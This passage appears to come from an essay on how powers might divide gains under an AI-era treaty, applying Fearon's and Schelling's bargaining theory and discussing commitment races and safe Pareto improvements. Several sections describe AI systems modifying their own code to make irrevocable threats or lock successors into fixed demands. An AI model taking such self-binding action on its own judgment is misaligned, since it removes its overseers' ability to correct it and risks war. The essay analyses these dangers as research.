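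One reply is that the world may get a singleton anyway. Bostrom argued that a single state or small group might use a technological lead to take power and harm everyone else, and that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. If conquest is the likely alternative, an enforcer that several rivals designed together is probably safer than one the winner designed alone. This reply is much weaker if a stable balance of power is possible.

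Whether such a balance is possible may depend on whether future technology favours attack or defence. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a future in which defenders hold a lasting advantage, especially once people have settled other star systems. Whoever controlled a star system at the start might then keep it indefinitely. A treaty violator could not easily conquer its neighbours, so they would have less need of an enforcer. But nobody could rescue people living under a tyrant, and an existing concentration of power might become permanent.

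Defenders of AI treaties also reply that their plans require much less power than a world state. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism but judge that risk to be smaller than on the present course. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers people who compared Plan A to a "global panopticon". The plan would require both countries to know where all the AI chips are, which is far less than watching everyone who uses them. This is a good answer for a chip registry, but not for an agency strong enough to defeat a great power, because the danger there comes from what the agency could do beyond tracking chips.

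Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that one society's failure would not bring down the rest. That would help people recognise and correct one country's mistakes. But a fault in the enforcer would still affect every country, unless the treaty had left its members strong enough together to shut the enforcer down.

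## How would the parties divide the gains from a treaty?

Inspectors can find out whether a government has taken more than its agreed share, but the parties must first agree on the shares. Bostrom thought reaching that agreement might be the main obstacle left if monitoring and enforcement came to require few resources (p. 182). In his example, two people could make a dollar through a deal, but each feels she deserves sixty cents and refuses to take less, so they make no deal and gain nothing.

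Better inspection would not help these two, because neither suspects the other of cheating. In an endnote (note 41, p. 289), Bostrom mentioned two further obstacles that he considered minor when the stakes are enormous. The parties must search for policies that would benefit them all, and some may value their autonomy for its own sake. He was probably right about the search, which superintelligent advisers should do well. Autonomy may matter more than he thought, since a power that values its independence highly enough may see no gain in a treaty.

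### What is there to divide?

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides could avoid the costs of war by settling beforehand. Suppose two states dispute $100. A war would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

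Let p be the chance that state A wins a war against state B, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the two states' costs of war as fractions of the prize. If neither state likes to gamble, both prefer a peaceful split to war whenever it gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon called this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the range is wider when war would be more destructive.

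Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each has private information about its own strength and a motive to bluff. If both were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from war, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Before the war of 1904–05, Japan knew much more than Russia about how well the Japanese army could fight. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

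The other reason is that states cannot always commit to keeping a bargain. A rising power may promise to be generous later, but its declining rival knows that nothing will enforce the promise and may prefer to fight now, while it is still relatively strong. Surprise attacks create a similar problem. If striking first gave either state an 80% chance of winning, each would expect $60 from an attack, and no peaceful split could give both of them that much.

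Fearon was less persuaded that some prizes cannot be divided, because states can compensate the loser or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

AI might weaken both of Fearon's main causes of war. Better inspection could reveal each side's real strength, and a machine able to bind itself could make the rising power's promise believable. But Fearon showed only that a range of acceptable deals exists. In his example, the two states save $40 by not fighting, and they still have to decide how to divide it.

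### Machines that can bind themselves

A negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. The economist Thomas Schelling describes this idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its opponent must decide whether a battle is worth fighting.

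People make such commitments imperfectly, since a minister who swears never to accept less than 60% of the gains can change her mind or lose her job. Bostrom thought that some machines might make unbreakable precommitments and let others confirm them (pp. 182–183). He suggested three methods (note 42, pp. 289–290). An AI could modify itself and then let observers read its code. An emulation, which is harder to read, could publicly use motivation selection on itself. Or a party could give a police force the power to hold that party to its own policy.

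Whoever commits first could then refuse any deal that gives it less than, say, 99% of the surplus, leaving the other side to choose between 1% and nothing. The surplus is what the deal adds to what the parties could get without it. In Fearon's example it is $40, so the first mover would get $69.60 and its rival $30.40. The rival would accept because war is worth only $30 to it. A state that can defend itself therefore keeps most of what its strength would have won, but a state with no army lacks this protection.

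The obvious defence is to commit in advance to refuse unfair offers and ignore blackmail. Once others know of the commitment, they gain nothing by making threats. Bostrom pointed out that whoever moves first still has the advantage and can use it either to deter exploitation or to demand most of the gains.

An agent that is stubborn by nature never has to hurry to commit, which might give it a further advantage. Bostrom suggested that evolution may have favoured people who ignore threats, or who would visibly rather fight to the death than suffer a slight discomfort (note 43, p. 290). But when two such agents meet, neither gives way, and the result may be total war, whereas weak-willed agents would at least have got something.

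A stubborn demand also works only if the others need the party making it. Suppose three powers could share 100 through a treaty, but any two could get 90 without the third. If one demands 60, the other two can leave it out and take 45 each rather than split the remaining 40. They have less room to exclude a power from a treaty on decisive weapons, because that power might build them.

### What happens when both demand at once?

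Bostrom's sixty-cent example becomes a simple game if two parties, A and B, divide a gain of 100 and each must demand either 40 or 60 without knowing the other's choice. Each gets its demand if the two demands total 100 or less. Otherwise both get nothing. In each cell below, A's share comes first.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

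If A expects B to demand 60, it should demand 40, and if it expects B to demand 40, it should demand 60. Both outcomes are stable and waste nothing, but each party prefers the one in which it gets 60. If the parties are alike and have no way to choose between these outcomes, the remaining equilibrium is for each to choose its demand at random. Let q be the chance that each demands 60. Demanding 40 always yields 40, while demanding 60 yields 60 × (1 − q) on average. A party is willing to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, which makes q one third.

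Both then demand 60 one time in nine, and the talks fail. Each party averages 40, so together they lose 20, a fifth of the gain. Failed talks cause about 11 of that loss. The other 9 are lost when both ask for 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. If the parties agreed beforehand to split any unclaimed amount equally, each would demand 60 only a fifth of the time, and the average loss would fall from 20 to 4.

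More extreme demands make the loss much worse. If each party had to demand either 80 or 20, the talks would fail 56% of the time by the same calculation. If each had to demand either 99 or 1, similar to Bostrom's example, the talks would fail 98% of the time.

### Would a sense of fairness help?

Bostrom hoped that the parties would settle on a norm of fairness as a Schelling point (p. 183). A Schelling point is an outcome that people choose because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it too. If two strangers must each write down a share of $100, and get nothing if their shares add up to more than $100, they will probably both write $50. In the game above, letting the parties demand 50 would give them an obvious way to avoid the loss.

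Real powers differ in population, wealth and military strength, so several divisions may stand out. A country with four times as many people as its rival might think an 80–20 split is fair, while the rival might think each country should get half. A shared human preference for fairness might not settle the choice, and Bostrom left a definitive answer to further analysis (note 44, p. 290).

Theorists have more than one definition of a fair bargain. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A values all 100 units of a resource equally, but B has everything it wants once it gets 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum gain. If A insists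 on 67 and B on 50, both can sincerely claim to be fair, but their demands add up to about 117 units when there are only 100.

### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, used these two definitions to show how a war might start. Two AI systems think about game theory, and each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, neither can back down.

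This adds a reason for haste to Bostrom's account. Both systems would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each does better by committing early, since the other will then have to adapt. An agent moves "first" if it commits before learning what its rival has done, even if the rival committed earlier. An agent that studies its rival thoroughly may therefore end up giving way to one that knows less.

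A delay in checking commitments makes it more likely that both parties will lock in incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gave an example in April 2026 in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either can verify what the other has done. If verification takes one minute and each AI acts at a random moment in the same hour, the chance of such a collision is about 3%. If the race to commit first pushes both into the first two minutes, the chance is 75%.

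One objection is that superintelligent systems would see the danger. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early may act on them before they are wise enough to see it. He answered the objection that people rarely carry out such threats by arguing that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code. He was not certain that the problem was big, and he described his claims as strong but "weakly held".

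*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, the author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw, leaving only the claim that the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

Commitments could also be less absolute. In the example with 50 and 67, B might accept A's demand slightly less than 75% of the time and refuse it otherwise. A would then average just under 50, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than B thinks is fair. The two would still reach a deal about three times in four, but a one-in-four chance of war is very high.

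### Making failure less costly

Parties that cannot agree on a fair division might still agree to make disagreement less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies changes to a game that are certain to leave every party at least as well off as before. The parties don't have to choose a fair outcome or predict how their negotiators will bargain.

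In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. A country that sends its army has an advantage over one that doesn't, so both would normally send armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only the country's leader, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions would face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but if both demanded the desert, two unarmed leaders would clash instead of two armies.

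The instruction to keep bargaining as though war were possible is essential, as the earlier game shows. Suppose that when both parties demand 60, they go to war and each loses 30. This risk makes them more cautious, so each demands 60 only two times in nine, and war breaks out about 5% of the time. Each still averages 40. If they simply abolished war, each would go back to demanding 60 a third of the time and would again average 40, because the harder bargaining would cancel the benefit. If their machines instead bargained as though war were still possible, the talks would fail only about 5% of the time, and neither party would lose anything when they did. The average would rise to about 41.5.

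Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that negotiators never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for a machine following fixed instructions, but less so if the machine knows that the feared war is only pretend. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's, or one country could send an army against an unarmed leader.

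The parties may therefore need to read and trust each other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines promises that the other side can catch being broken afterwards by watching what happens. The first kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain options. Such a promise is more like an ordinary arms treaty and has the same weakness, which is that detection may come too late.

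The Center on Long-Term Risk considered a version in which two AIs bargain as usual but, if talks fail, simulate a war and honour its result. It thought AIs would probably use such safe Pareto improvements by default, but listed ways this could go wrong. A party might bargain more aggressively once failed talks did less harm. Some rivals might refuse to take part, and others might insist on different versions of the improvement, which would bring back the original dispute. Early AIs might also make crude commitments that rule the method out.

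*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines how far the method can reduce losses from failed coordination. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper identifies conditions under which each agent would choose the method for itself and end up no worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the game above, two parties that both demanded 60 would get at least 40 each instead of nothing. The result assumes, among other things, that each agent can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. Governments cannot do this with one another, and nobody has shown how to do it with large AI models.

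### Would bargaining delay the treaty?

Bostrom saw no clear reason why bargaining would long delay an agreement that the parties would eventually reach (p. 184). Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives one. It models states that first bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, the agreement is easier to enforce, because each side has more to lose by cheating. But the terms also matter for longer, so states have more reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon found evidence of this in trade and arms control negotiations.

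Suppose a party can have 40 units a year immediately or hold out for 60 a year, and is certain that its rival will eventually give in. If the treaty covers the next 30 years, the party gains by holding out as long as the rival gives in within less than ten years. If it covers 3,000 years, the party gains as long as the wait is less than 1,000. A treaty that divided the resources of space and had a permanent enforcer would therefore give its parties a very strong reason to hold out.

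Bostrom's best defence is that waiting may be dangerous after the transition. Suppose that each day without a treaty brings a 1% chance that a party loses everything in a war or to a rival's breakthrough. Even if the party were otherwise certain to get 60 instead of 40 in the end, holding out for more than about 40 days would not be worth the risk, and its rival has the same reason to hurry.

Faster thinking alone does not settle how the parties would divide the gains. States often hold out to show that they can withstand delay, and a machine may get through a million rounds of argument in an afternoon too easily for that to prove anything. But if the parties could verify each other's resolve by reading code, they would not need to prove it by waiting. Bostrom's claim is therefore more plausible for machines that can read each other's code than for governments that use fast but secretive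 advisers.

Dutta (2024) offers some further support. In his model, a party that backs down from a demand suffers a loss, and the parties either agree at once or make incompatible demands and concede after a delay. As the loss from conceding becomes extremely large, the outcomes that survive renegotiation converge on a single efficient one. But in equilibrium the parties correctly anticipate each other's strategies, which two AIs built in secret might fail to do. Backing down also remains possible in Dutta's model, however large the loss.

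Truly unbreakable commitments would prevent either side from giving in. Two human governments that each demand 60% of the gains may argue for years until one backs down, but two machines irrevocably committed to the same demands would never agree. Bostrom may therefore be right that few agreements would arrive late, partly because some that would otherwise have arrived late would never be reached.

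Bostrom thought that if the talks failed, the parties might fight until one side won and formed a singleton, or fight without end. Fearon's reasoning suggests that fighting could sometimes lead back to a settlement, because it reveals which side is stronger. Machines could not settle if their commitments forbade it, so the parties would be safer if their commitments lapsed whenever their demands turned out to be incompatible. But such a clause would weaken a party's bargaining position, so each would want the other to adopt it first.

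War might also come before AI can negotiate a treaty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to the period before advanced AI arrives and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because states cannot commit to keeping an agreement. A country about to gain a decisive advantage would have to promise not to use it, years before it had an AI that could make the promise binding.
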